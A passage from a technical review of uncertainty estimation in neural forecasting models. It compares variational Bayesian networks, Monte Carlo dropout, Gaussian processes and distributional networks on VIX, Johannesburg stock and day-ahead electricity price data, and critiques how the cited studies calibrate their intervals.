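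| 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.095 |
| 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.127 |

The study's highest and lowest factors come with errors close to those in the first and last rows, and its other results lie near the same curve. Hortúa and Mora therefore probably used the formula as printed, which would make their intervals roughly 1.25 to 2.5 times too wide. Multiplying the standard deviation by the reported factor would not correct this. For the worst network, the "95%" interval would still contain 99.9% of outcomes.

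Hortúa and Mora also don't state which data they fitted the factors to. If they used the test year, the improved curves for that year are not evidence that the correction works on new data.

The study concludes that normalizing flows give the best calibration. The flows had the highest factor for all three networks, but for the TCN they led the plain trick by only 0.02. The plain trick and Flipout differed by 0.11 even though they are meant to produce the same distribution, so differences of that size can evidently come from training alone, and the study reports only one result per combination.

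### The choice of prior

The first nine results used a standard normal prior. The ELBO then charges each weight a penalty of

½ (σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²)

which is smallest at μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the data provide no information about a weight, its σ stays near 1, and the weight adds noise to every draw. The penalty also makes large weights costly. Under this prior, a weight of 5 has a density about 270,000 times lower than a weight of 0. Under a Cauchy prior it is only 26 times lower, so a few weights can grow large where the data support it. A log-uniform prior gives equal probability to each order of magnitude.

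With normalizing flows and these heavy-tailed priors, the factor rose to 0.980 for the TCN (Cauchy), 0.986 for WaveNet (log-uniform) and 0.942 for the transformer (log-uniform). Over 250 independent days, the factor of a perfectly calibrated forecast would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the first two are within one standard error of 1. Hortúa and Mora don't report RMSEs for these versions, and it is unclear whether they chose the priors based on test results.

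The Cauchy result has a further problem. The paper's printed penalty for this prior equals the normal prior's penalty plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't affect training. If the program used this formula, switching to the Cauchy prior changed nothing, and the better factor would come from chance or from other settings, such as the number of hidden layers. The formula may only be a misprint, but comparing the priors with everything else held fixed would show whether the prior made the difference.

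### A calm test year

The VIX reached its highest value, 82.69, in March 2020, which is in the training data. The test year, from about August 2022 to July 2023, contained no crash and was easier to forecast than the validation year before it. The ordinary TCN had an RMSE of 0.382 in the validation year, twice its RMSE in the test year, so an interval of the right width for the validation year would have been about twice as wide as needed in the test year. This alone could explain most of the scaling factors. *Forecasting and modelling the VIX using Neural Networks* (Netshivhambe, 2022) split the data into calm and crisis periods and also got its best forecasts in the calm period.

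The mean-field approximation may also have widened the intervals. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear regression, mean-field inference overstates model uncertainty, on average, for inputs like those in the training data, even though it has a reputation for understating uncertainty.

Take a linear model whose two inputs are today's VIX and yesterday's, each measured from its average. The two are usually almost equal, so the data determine the sum of the weights well and their difference poorly. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.01 in the direction of the sum and 1 in the direction of the difference. Mean-field inference can't represent this dependence. It gives both weights the harmonic mean of the two variances:

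2 / (1/0.01 + 1/1) = 0.0198

The forecast variance is about twice as large as it should be when the inputs are equal, but about 25 times too small when today's VIX jumps and yesterday's was average. The intervals are therefore too wide on ordinary days and can be much too narrow at the start of a crash.

The theorem should apply fairly well to the VIX networks, whose only Bayesian layer combines fixed features. It is also consistent with the better results of normalizing flows, which allow weights to vary together. For full networks, Odgers and colleagues have only preliminary evidence from two networks trained on a sine curve, where the wider network had much wider intervals around the same data. Reporting the two variance terms separately in the VIX study could test this explanation, because the theorem concerns only model uncertainty, while a calm test year would mainly make the noise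 term too large.

Under either explanation, applying a factor from a calm year to a crash is risky. Odgers and colleagues found that shrinking the model uncertainty improved predictions for familiar inputs, but unfamiliar inputs often needed more uncertainty. A factor below one would narrow the intervals just when they should widen. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) warns of the same danger with conformal corrections fitted in quiet markets.

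### Networks and corrections under changed conditions

*Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also reports that variational networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar data, and attributes this to the approximation rather than to Bayesian inference. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximations, including mean-field inference, on sleep recordings of rodents from other laboratories, genotypes and species. The best methods combined several networks trained from different starting points. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* also found that combinations of variational networks could compete with Monte Carlo sampling with much less computation. Neither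 study used prices, but training several networks would be an easy addition to the VIX study.

Another approach is to train the network to handle changes in its inputs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) fits the variational distribution to several artificially shifted versions of the data and reports better calibration than existing methods under these changes.

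Recalibrating models on early forecasts has mixed results on later ones. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) fitted quantile maps to the earliest 20% of forecasts from large pretrained models and tested them on later forecasts. Calibration improved in 62% of the combinations of model and dataset, and improved most where it had been worst.

Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain one way a fixed map can fail. In one simulation, the forecasts alternated between periods of being too narrow and too wide. The errors nearly cancelled, so the fixed map changed almost nothing. A map that updated after every outcome raised the average log score (the log predictive likelihood described earlier) by 0.07 to 0.09 more than the fixed map did. When the miscalibration was constant, the updating map scored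 about 0.02 lower than the fixed one because it kept adjusting to random variation.

An updating map also adjusts to a change only after the forecasts have missed. Wu and Griffin therefore trained a small network to choose the correction from the shape of the current forecast. In the same simulation, the network responded in the first period after the forecasts became too wide, while the other maps brought almost no improvement for at least 30 periods.

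Their test on monthly returns of nine currencies against the dollar, from 1990 to 2020, was less encouraging. A combination of 32 models was already close to calibrated, and no recalibration method significantly improved its log score for any currency. Some fixed maps made the score significantly worse. A second way of combining forecasts gave intervals that were too wide. The updating maps improved these intervals, raising performance on the interval score for the yen by about 7%.

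## Coverage and width compared: two Johannesburg stocks

Any interval can reach 95% coverage if it is wide enough, so a comparison of methods needs both coverage and width. *Bayesian Deep Learning and Probabilistic Forecasting of Stock Prices* (Nelufhangani and Maposa, 2026) reports both for three methods on two Johannesburg-listed stocks, the bank FirstRand and the insurer Discovery.

The data run from January 2005 to June 2025. Each day has 11 inputs: the opening, highest, lowest and closing prices, the trading volume and six technical indicators, such as moving averages. The models take 60 days of inputs at a time. They were trained on the first 60% of the data, validated on the next 20% and tested on the last 20%, about 1,030 days. One model is a Bayesian network with two hidden layers, trained by variational inference like the VIX networks. The others are an LSTM with Monte Carlo dropout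 and a Gaussian process regression.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a protection against overfitting. It sets randomly chosen hidden units to zero at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Users normally switch it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and produces a forecast like this:

1. Feed the inputs to the trained network and set each hidden unit to zero with a fixed probability, here 0.2.
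2. Record the output.
3. Repeat with new random choices, here 100 times.
4. Take the mean of the outputs as the forecast and their variance as the model uncertainty.
5. Add the variance of the market noise, and extend the interval 1.96 standard deviations either side of the forecast.

Suppose two hidden units add 2 and 3 to the output. With a dropout rate of 0.2, both stay active in 64% of runs, giving an output of 5. The output is 3 in 16% of runs, 2 in another 16% and 0 in the remaining 4%. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.44.

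Nelufhangani and Maposa leave out the fifth step. Their variance formula for both networks accounts only for differences between runs, while their Gaussian process includes a noise term.

### The Bayesian reading and its critics

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained with dropout already performs approximate Bayesian inference. Switching a unit off is equivalent to setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so random switching defines a distribution q over the weights. The parameters of q are the weights' values when the units are on.

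Training q by variational inference means maximising the ELBO, which has two terms. With normal noise, the fit term is a squared error averaged over q, and one random dropout pattern per training example gives an unbiased estimate of it. The other term, the distance from the prior, reduces approximately to weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. Ordinary dropout training already minimises the resulting quantity, so a user can get a posterior from an existing dropout network with some extra runs.

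The derivation also supplies the missing noise variance:

noise variance = 2Nλ / (p l²)

N is the number of training examples, λ the weight decay strength, p the probability of keeping a unit, and l a prior setting for how smooth the function should be. Zhu and Laptev used held-out errors instead of this formula because the uncertainty it gives can change drastically with l, which nobody knows in advance.

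Critics of the Bayesian reading point out that the spread of the runs responds very little to the data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, if the other training settings stay the same. Copying does not change the average error, so training finds the same weights. A real posterior would narrow because each copy would count as new evidence, just as it narrows with more data in the earlier example of daily returns.

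Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out what does set the spread in the simplest case, a sum of K equal weights with dropout rate d, trained on outcomes with average ȳ:

variance = K d (1 − d) ȳ² / (K(1 − d) + d)²

The formula doesn't include the scatter of the outcomes. With 50 weights and a dropout rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is 7% of ȳ, and raising the rate to 0.5 doubles it to 14%. In the experiment with 500 weights, raising the standard deviation of the data from 1 to 10 increased the variance of the runs only from 0.058 to 0.076.

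The formula's dependence on ȳ is a problem for financial forecasts. If the network forecasts daily returns that average 0.05%, the formula with 50 weights gives a standard deviation of 0.0035%, however volatile the share is. The Johannesburg study standardises its prices, so ȳ is the distance from the average training price, and the spread would be close to zero for prices near that average. Larger networks with several nonlinear layers don't follow the formula exactly, though Verdoja and Kyrki saw the same tendencies in a small one. Zhu and Laptev, by contrast, found their uncertainty estimates fairly stable over a reasonable range of dropout rates.

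In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) object to the shape of the distribution. A model with ten weights has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 dropout patterns, and in their test none of the resulting functions was the true one, so the true function had a probability of zero. That is a harsh standard for forecasting, since an interval can have the right spread without the exact function. Their objection to how the dropout rate is set matters more here. The user picks the probability of dropping a unit, often for accuracy, without updating it from the data. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate from the data improves the approximation but doesn't guarantee how close it comes to exact inference.

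A trader would most want the spread to grow in unfamiliar conditions. Gal and Ghahramani found that it did when they extrapolated carbon dioxide readings beyond the training period. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, found otherwise on simulated curves with a gap in the training data. The intervals from a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while those from dropout stayed about equally wide everywhere. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different starting point, restored much of the widening but required more training.

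### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process puts a distribution directly on functions, without a network or weights. It assumes that outcomes for similar inputs are correlated, and a formula called the kernel sets how fast the correlation falls as inputs move apart. The forecast is a weighted combination of past outcomes in which similar days count most. With one past observation, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the forecast variance is 1 − ρ²/1.1 + 0.1, where ρ is the new input's correlation with the old one. The variance is therefore 0.19 for an identical input and 1.1 for an unrelated one. Once the kernel is fixed, the width depends on where the inputs lie, not on how far recent forecasts missed. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends plain Gaussian processes for up to about 10 to 20 inputs. The Johannesburg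 version has 660 inputs, 11 for each of 60 days.

### The reported results

These are the test results, with errors and widths in the units of the quoted share prices:

| Share | Method | Coverage of 95% interval | Mean width | Mean absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstRand | Gaussian process | 0.94 | 172.8 | 72.27 | 102.80 |
| FirstRand | LSTM with dropout | 0.96 | 496.5 | 133.49 | 175.21 |
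| FirstRand | Bayesian network | 0.95 | 398.2 | 63.78 | 83.29 |
| Discovery | Gaussian process | 0.92 | 568.3 | 115.15 | 226.19 |
| Discovery | LSTM with dropout | 0.95 | 981.6 | 337.39 | 452.78 |
| Discovery | Bayesian network | 0.94 | 842.7 | 144.56 | 201.50 |

Nelufhangani and Maposa prefer the Bayesian network, which they say best balances coverage and width. For FirstRand, their results support the Gaussian process instead. The standard error of coverage over 1,030 days is about 0.7 percentage points, so coverages of 0.94 and 0.95 are indistinguishable, especially after rounding to two decimals. But the Bayesian network's intervals are 2.3 times as wide as the Gaussian process's.

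The Discovery results support their choice better. The Gaussian process's coverage of 0.92 means about 83 misses where 52 were expected, and it fails Kupiec's test with a statistic of about 16.6 against a critical value of 3.84. The Bayesian network passes with a coverage of 0.94, and its intervals are 14% narrower than those from dropout. But if the Gaussian process's errors were normal, widening its intervals by 12% would raise its coverage to 95%. The intervals would then have a mean width of about 636 and still be a quarter narrower than the Bayesian network's.

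Narrower intervals with equal coverage can have a worse interval score if their misses are larger. On FirstRand, if the Bayesian network's misses added no penalty, the Gaussian process would lose its advantage once its own misses averaged 94 points outside the interval. The study reports neither the score nor the size of the misses. It also does not test whether the misses cluster, although about 50 per model would have been enough for a test.

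The paper's text contradicts its tables in two places. On Discovery, the Gaussian process had a lower mean absolute error than the Bayesian network, 115.15 against 144.56, but the text describes the Bayesian network's error as 20% lower. The dropout version of the LSTM had RMSEs 45% and 69% higher than the standard LSTM's 121.03 and 267.40, but the text concludes that all three Bayesian methods beat the standard LSTM.

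Nelufhangani and Maposa recommend the dropout LSTM to risk officers because they consider its wide intervals conservative. But the intervals' coverage was 0.95 to 0.96, about what 95% intervals should achieve. The extra width compensated for poor forecasts and left no margin of safety.

*Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) provides some outside support for preferring variational networks to dropout. In forecasts on seven datasets, the coverage of 90% intervals was off by an average of 3.3 percentage points for a variational network and 4.9 for dropout. At the 70% level, however, dropout came closest to the target coverage of all the methods tested.

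### Widths that don't match the errors

For normal errors with constant variance, a 95% interval extends 1.96 times the RMSE either side of the forecast. Dividing half the mean width by the RMSE shows how far the study's intervals are from this:

| Share | Method | Half-width / RMSE | Coverage if errors were normal | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FirstRand | Gaussian process | 0.84 | 60% | 94% |
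| FirstRand | LSTM with dropout | 1.42 | 84% | 96% |
| FirstRand | Bayesian network | 2.39 | 98% | 95% |
| Discovery | Gaussian process | 1.26 | 79% | 92% |
| Discovery | LSTM with dropout | 1.08 | 72% | 95% |
| Discovery | Bayesian network | 2.09 | 96% | 94% |

The figures for the Bayesian network are plausible. The others need an explanation, above all the Gaussian process on FirstRand.

Changing volatility could explain at most part of the discrepancy. Good intervals are narrow on most days and wide on a few volatile days, which dominate the RMSE. But if errors were normal each day and the intervals followed their standard deviation perfectly, the mean absolute error would be 0.41 times the average half-width of 86.4, or about 35, whereas the reported figure is 72.27.

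Even if a few very large misses raised the RMSE, the errors on covered days must have averaged at least 54 points for the reported errors and the 94% coverage all to be true. The paper prints ten sample forecasts from April and May 2021, near the start of the test period, and in nine of them the interval extends only about 43 points on either side. Either later intervals were much wider, or the errors and the coverage come from different runs.

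The Bayesian network's sample intervals for Discovery are also hard to reconcile with the reported average width of 842.7, since all ten are between 2,127 and 2,940 wide.

The same sample raises doubts about what the models were forecasting. FirstRand's close moved by an average of 116 points a day over these dates, so simply repeating the previous day's close would have given an average error of 116 points. On the same days, the Gaussian process was off by an average of 31 points and the Bayesian network by 47. The Gaussian process came within 4 points of the close on 28 and 29 April, after rises of 97 and 166 points. This accuracy would be extraordinary for a true forecast, but easy to achieve if the inputs included that day's prices. The paper uses all the daily prices as inputs and never states how far ahead the models forecast.

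The interval widths also suggest that the inputs included data from the day being forecast. FirstRand fell 218 points on 30 April, and both models issued much wider intervals for that day, then returned to their usual width the next trading day. If the inputs had ended the day before, the fall could have widened only later intervals. Nelufhangani and Maposa praise the Gaussian process for signalling turbulence on 30 April, but even its widened interval missed the close by 52 points.

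The dropout LSTM's output looks more like genuine forecasting. Seven of its ten sample forecasts for FirstRand are within 54 points of the previous day's close, so its larger errors may only mean that its task was harder. Its intervals for Discovery did not contain the actual price on 6 and 7 May, during a steep rise, but two consecutive misses are too few to support a conclusion.

None of this proves that same-day prices leaked into the inputs. Rerunning the three models with inputs that end the day before would show whether they did, and adding the naive forecast as a benchmark would show whether any of the models improves on it. The study's only simple benchmark is ARIMA, a linear model of past prices, which had an RMSE of 261 on FirstRand. ARIMA is usually about as accurate as the naive forecast one day ahead, but the naive forecast's RMSE on the sample days was only about 129.

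### Dropout with a noise term

*HQNN-CL*, the partly quantum network from November 2026, avoids several of these problems. It forecasts the next day's return from the previous ten days, so the horizon is clear. Its network also outputs a noise variance for each day, which is added to the variance across 50 dropout runs. The program then multiplies the combined standard deviation by a single factor, the temperature, chosen to bring coverage on the validation data as close as possible to 95%. Apart from this target, the correction works like the standard deviation scaling described for the VIX.

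Coverage ranged from 89.5% for Teradata to 96.5% for Systems Limited over a test period of about 490 days. Microsoft and Systems Limited passed Kupiec's test, Tata narrowly failed with a statistic of 4.4, and Teradata clearly failed with 24. Teradata's intervals were overconfident, missing twice as often as they should have, although the paper's table labels them "slightly conservative".

Kupiec's test is a little strict here because it ignores sampling error in the temperature, which was fitted on only about 245 validation days. Counting the error from both the validation and test samples, coverage has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Tata's shortfall of 2.2 points could therefore be chance, but Teradata's shortfall of 5.5 points is still too large for that. A single temperature fitted to the earlier period evidently didn't suit the later one.

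*HQNN-CL* reports no interval widths, but it gives the CRPS, which equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number. For Microsoft, the CRPS is 3.58 and the mean absolute error is 4.71, so the distribution scores 24% better than the point forecast. The improvement is 25% for Systems Limited and 29% for Tata. It should be 29% if errors are normal and the stated width is right every day, so Tata has the best result on this measure despite its low coverage.

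The paper also sorts days into three volatility regimes and gives the RMSE in each. For Microsoft, the error is about 5.7 dollars in the calmest regime and 10.4 in the most volatile. The plots show wider intervals in volatile periods, but the paper doesn't report coverage for each regime, so we can't tell whether they widened enough.

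## Networks that output a distribution: day-ahead electricity prices

Monte Carlo dropout shows how much a network's forecasts vary between runs, but the user has to add the market noise separately. A network can also learn the noise directly by outputting the parameters of a probability distribution, such as a mean and a standard deviation, instead of a single price. These parameters can change with every forecast. Electricity prices are a hard test of this approach because the right distribution may be narrow at 3 a.m. and wide and lopsided at 6 p.m.

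### A market with little storage

Electricity storage is limited, so production has to match consumption at all times. Consumption varies with the weather and working hours, and much of production depends on wind and sun. When supply is tight, a small increase in demand can cause a price spike. When wind and solar output is high and demand is low, the price can turn negative, meaning producers pay buyers to take their electricity.

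Both extremes have become more common in Britain. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, report that the annual median price varied by about £18 per megawatt-hour between 2023 and 2025, while the highest price of the year rose from £260 to £620. The number of hours with negative prices rose from 86 to 149.

These extremes are partly predictable. In the British data for 2023 and 2024, no price was negative when forecast demand exceeded forecast wind and solar output by more than 5 gigawatts. When the gap was at least 30 gigawatts, 40% of prices were above £150.

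Most of the studies below forecast prices in the day-ahead auction. Buyers and sellers submit orders for each hour of the next day before a deadline, which is noon in Germany. For each hour, the exchange combines the orders into a supply curve and a demand curve, and the price where they cross applies to every trade in that hour. The exchange publishes all 24 prices at once, so a forecaster has to predict them all from the same past prices, fuel prices, and forecasts of the next day's demand, wind and sun.

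### Training on the likelihood

In the simplest version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each hour. Nix and Weigend introduced this design in 1994, as Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021) note in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability density that the network gave to the actual price y. For a normal distribution, this is

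loss = log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + constant

The second term penalises errors relative to the predicted spread, σ. The first term grows with σ, so the network cannot lower the loss just by predicting a huge spread. If σ is the same for every forecast, fitting μ means minimising the squared error, so ordinary training is a special case.

Suppose a network's errors have a true standard deviation of €10. Leaving out the constant, the loss depends on the stated spread like this:

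| Stated σ | Average loss | Loss on a single €30 error |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | 3.61 | 19.61 |
| €10 | 2.80 | 6.80 |
| €20 | 3.12 | 4.12 |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted spread is correct. Predicting half the correct spread raises the average loss by 0.81, while predicting double raises it by only 0.32. When σ is too small, most of the increase comes from a few large errors.

This sensitivity is a drawback when prices spike. With σ at €10, a spike that the forecast misses by €100 adds 50 to the total loss, as much as the squared-error terms of a hundred ordinary hours. A distribution with heavier tails treats such a spike as less surprising. One option is Johnson's SU distribution, which transforms a standard normal variable z:

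y = μ + σ sinh((z − ν) / τ)

The hyperbolic sine, sinh, is nearly linear around zero and grows exponentially away from it, so it stretches the tails. A smaller τ makes them heavier, and ν makes the distribution lopsided. With τ = 1 and ν = −0.5, for example, the 95% interval extends 5.3σ above the median and 2.6σ below it. The network now needs four outputs for each hour instead of two.

### Deep ensembles

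A network like this has a single set of weights, so the spread it outputs does not separately account for model uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed addressing this by training several networks from different random starting points, each on a proper score such as the likelihood, and combining their distributions. The method uses no priors or posteriors. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but may disagree elsewhere.

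The usual way to combine the networks' forecasts is a mixture, which averages the probabilities they assign to each price. The variance formula from the first section then applies, with networks in place of posterior draws. Suppose four networks predict means of €50, €54, €58 and €62, each with a standard deviation of €6. The noise term is 36 and the variance of the means is 20, so the mixture has a standard deviation of √56, or about €7.50.

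Another way to combine the forecasts is to average their quantiles. The combined 95th percentile is the average of the four 95th percentiles, and likewise for every other level. In the example, this gives a normal distribution with a mean of €56 and a standard deviation of €6, which no longer reflects the disagreement between the networks.

Calvo-Pardo and colleagues used simulations to test a variant in which each network has a different random selection of units permanently switched off. At the 95% and 99% levels, its coverage was about as accurate as that of Monte Carlo dropout and of the bootstrap, which retrains networks on resampled data. At the 90% level, its coverage was more accurate than both. It also kept the correct coverage over a reasonable range of dropout rates, whereas Monte Carlo dropout did so only at particular rates.

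### Bayesian weights in Italy and Belgium

A network can have both random weights and a learned noise level. *Bayesian deep learning based method for probabilistic forecast of day-ahead electricity prices* (Brusaferri, Matteucci and colleagues, 2019) presents such a model for the Italian and Belgian auctions. Some layers have fixed weights and extract features, while others have random weights trained by mean-field variational inference, as in the VIX study. A second network outputs the noise level for each forecast, with errors assumed to be normal.

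They trained a separate model for each hour of the day, with hidden layers of 250 and 150 units. The inputs were recent prices, the day and week, and forecasts of demand and generation. The data began in January 2015, and the test year ran from November 2017 to October 2018. The benchmark was a network of the same size with fixed weights.

| | Italy | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, Bayesian network (€) | 9.0 | 11.3 |
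| RMSE, ordinary network (€) | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| CRPS, Bayesian network (€) | 7.46 | 9.29 |

The Bayesian version was about as accurate as the ordinary one, and Brusaferri and colleagues don't claim it was better. They consider the predictive distribution its main advantage, but they report no interval coverage and no CRPS for any other method, so their comparison doesn't show whether the distribution was any good.

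The reported CRPS figures don't match the paper's tables of hourly results, which average only 6.3 for Italy and 7.1 for Belgium. Even these lower figures are worse than the same point forecasts would have scored with a constant spread instead of the learned one. If every hour had a normal distribution with a standard deviation equal to the RMSE, the average CRPS couldn't exceed 0.602 times the RMSE, whatever the shape of the errors, because the score rises less than proportionally with the squared error. That limit is 5.4 for Italy and 6.8 for Belgium.

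The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the test year's RMSE in advance. This could explain the whole difference for Belgium, but for Italy a constant spread would still win even if the forecaster had guessed it 30% too low. If the Italian errors were normal, an average CRPS of 6.3 would mean that the stated spread was either about a fifth of the correct spread or more than twice it. Counting how often prices fell within the stated intervals would have shown whether the spread was too narrow or too wide.

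### Four networks for Germany

In *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022) used networks without random weights and measured how often actual prices fell within the predicted intervals. Each network outputs 24 distributions at once, one for each hour of the next day, either normal or Johnson's SU. They tested the networks on German prices for 554 days, from late June 2019 to the end of 2020, and retrained them every day on the latest four years of data.

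Before the test, they ran the search for the best settings four times, which gave four quite different networks. One had 565 and 962 units in its first two layers, for instance, while another had 940 and 58. Their errors on the data used for the search were within 2% of each other, but their test scores differed by up to 10%. They could not have known in advance which network would do best, so they combined all four in two ways, as a mixture and by averaging quantiles.

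The naive benchmark repeats the previous day's prices, or those from a week earlier for Mondays and weekends, and takes its distribution from past errors. The other two benchmarks start from point forecasts, one from a linear regression with many inputs and the other from ordinary networks. Quantile regression averaging then converts these forecasts into a distribution by fitting a separate linear formula for each percentile to the previous 182 days.

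The score is the pinball loss averaged over 99 percentiles. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 for every euro by which the price exceeds the predicted percentile and 0.05 for every euro by which it falls short. The average is half the CRPS as defined earlier. The last two columns show how many of the 24 hours of the day passed Kupiec's test.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error (€) | Average pinball loss | Hours passed, 50% interval | Hours passed, 90% interval |
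|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9.34 | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |
| Linear regression, quantile regression | 4.16 | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
| Ordinary networks, quantile regression | 3.67 | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Normal output, mixture | 3.66 | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Normal output, averaged quantiles | 3.67 | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Johnson's SU, mixture | 3.54 | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Johnson's SU, averaged quantiles | 3.56 | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |

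The networks' absolute errors are about 60% smaller than the naive forecast's, whereas no network beat the naive forecast for the S&P 500. The centre of the electricity price distribution can be forecast as well as its width, so a good model can improve the forecasts of both.

Johnson's SU with averaged quantiles had the best score, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant. It scored 18% better than the linear regression and about 4% better than the normal-distribution version. But its 90% intervals were less reliable than the normal version's, passing the reliability test in 13 hours rather than 20.

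A calibrated forecast should pass the test in about 23 of 24 hours, because the test wrongly rejects 5% of correct intervals. With 554 days, a 90% interval passes if its coverage is between 87.5% and 92.2%. Only the naive forecast reached 23 hours, but its intervals have to be very wide, and its score was almost three times as bad as the best forecast's. Marcjasz and colleagues didn't test whether the misses clustered.

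Mixtures are the textbook way to include model uncertainty, but they did surprisingly badly, passing at the 90% level in only 6 and 4 hours. The paper reports only the number of passes, but the intervals were probably too wide, because a mixture's 90% interval is usually wider than the one from averaged quantiles. Each network learns its spread from its own errors, which are larger than those of the four-network average. The predicted spread was probably large enough already, so adding the disagreement between networks counted some of the uncertainty twice.

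Dividing the CRPS by the RMSE removes the effect of price levels and allows a rough comparison with the Bayesian model. With the pinball losses doubled, and quantiles averaged where there are several networks, the ratio is 0.42 for Johnson's SU, 0.45 for the normal output and 0.50 for the naive forecast. For the Bayesian model it is 0.70 in Italy and 0.63 in Belgium, even with the lower CRPS figures. These ratios provide no evidence that random weights improved the distribution, but they also depend on how fat-tailed the errors are, so they can't replace a test of both models on the same days.

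A later network makes no assumption about the distribution's shape. *Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (2023) tested it on German prices with 252 inputs, against benchmarks that included Marcjasz and colleagues' network. It did not beat all of them, but it improved the forecasts in some periods, and the paper recommends it as a complement.

### Spikes in Britain

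In the British study from November 2026, Agrawal and O'Sullivan examine the hours when prices are extreme. They forecast every hour of 2025 using only information available before the auction's deadline. They train a separate LSTM for each of eleven quantiles, using the pinball loss so that it outputs the quantile directly, and average the forecasts from three starting points. They compare the LSTMs mainly with a quantile regression forest, a large set of decision trees that finds past hours similar to the one being forecast and takes the quantiles from the prices in those hours.

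| Forecast | CRPS (£) | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width (£) | Interval score | Coverage when price exceeded £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hour, past year | 15.55 | 86.4% | 92.7 | 147.4 | 0% |
| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 36.8 | 67.6 | 8% |
| Linear point forecasts, quantile regression | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% |
| Quantile forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
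| LSTM | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Last three combined | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

The combination uses the linear point forecasts, the forest and the LSTM. The LSTM looks like the best single model on CRPS, width and overall coverage, although its lead over the forest in CRPS isn't statistically significant. But it covered only 6 of the 52 hours with prices above £200, while the forest covered 37. The forest keeps past spikes unchanged in its distributions, so it can forecast another spike, though never a price above the highest in its training data. The LSTM learns a smooth function from data with few spikes, and its upper quantiles stay closer to ordinary prices.

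The last column selects hours by their outcome. Prices should rise above even a perfect 90% interval in 5% of hours, or about 438 times in the year, and those hours will include many of the highest prices. Low coverage above £200 therefore doesn't prove that an interval was wrong when the forecaster issued it. Scores that use every hour are better evidence. The forest's upper tail was also more accurate by pinball loss at the 95th percentile, 1.22 against the LSTM's 1.39, and its interval score was better despite its wider intervals.

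Combining the models improved the CRPS and the interval score and kept the intervals about as narrow as the LSTM's. A conformal correction of the LSTM, by contrast, raised coverage of prices above £200 to only 19%.

Networks don't always beat linear models in this market. Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite an earlier test on British prices from March to September 2022, during the energy crisis. An LSTM that output a distribution had a CRPS of £16.78, compared with £10.95 for a linear quantile regression.

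### Pretrained models

All the networks described so far were trained on data from the market they forecast. Pretrained forecasting models, also called time series foundation models, learn general patterns from large collections of time series, such as traffic, weather and sales data. A user can apply one to a new series without further training ("zero-shot") or fine-tune it on local data. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) dates the release of two well-known models, Chronos to March 2024 and Moirai to June 2024.

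Like the much smaller German networks, Moirai outputs the parameters of a distribution and is trained to maximize the likelihood of the data. Its distribution is a mixture of four, including a fat-tailed Student-t and a skewed log-normal. Chronos divides the range of values into bins and predicts a probability for each bin, much as a language model does for each possible next word. Sampling a price for each hour in turn, and repeating this many times, gives a distribution of price paths.

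*Assessing the Performance–Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting* (Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues, 2026) tests both on the joint market of Germany and Luxembourg in 2024, using ChronosX, an extension of Chronos that accepts additional inputs. It compares them with NHITS, a small network that produces several point forecasts by Monte Carlo dropout or by sampling weights from an approximate posterior. Quantile regression then turns these draws into a distribution. This avoids a weakness of the cryptocurrency study. The spread of the draws doesn't have to match the spread of prices, because the regression learns the relation between them from held-out data.

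The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a quantile's stated probability and the share of prices that fell below that quantile.

| Forecast | CRPS (€) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Same hour, last 28 days | 19.90 | not reported |
| NHITS, trained on this market | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Moirai, zero-shot | 16.63 | 0.047 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | 15.76 | 0.060 |
| Moirai, fine-tuned | 14.22 | 0.042 |
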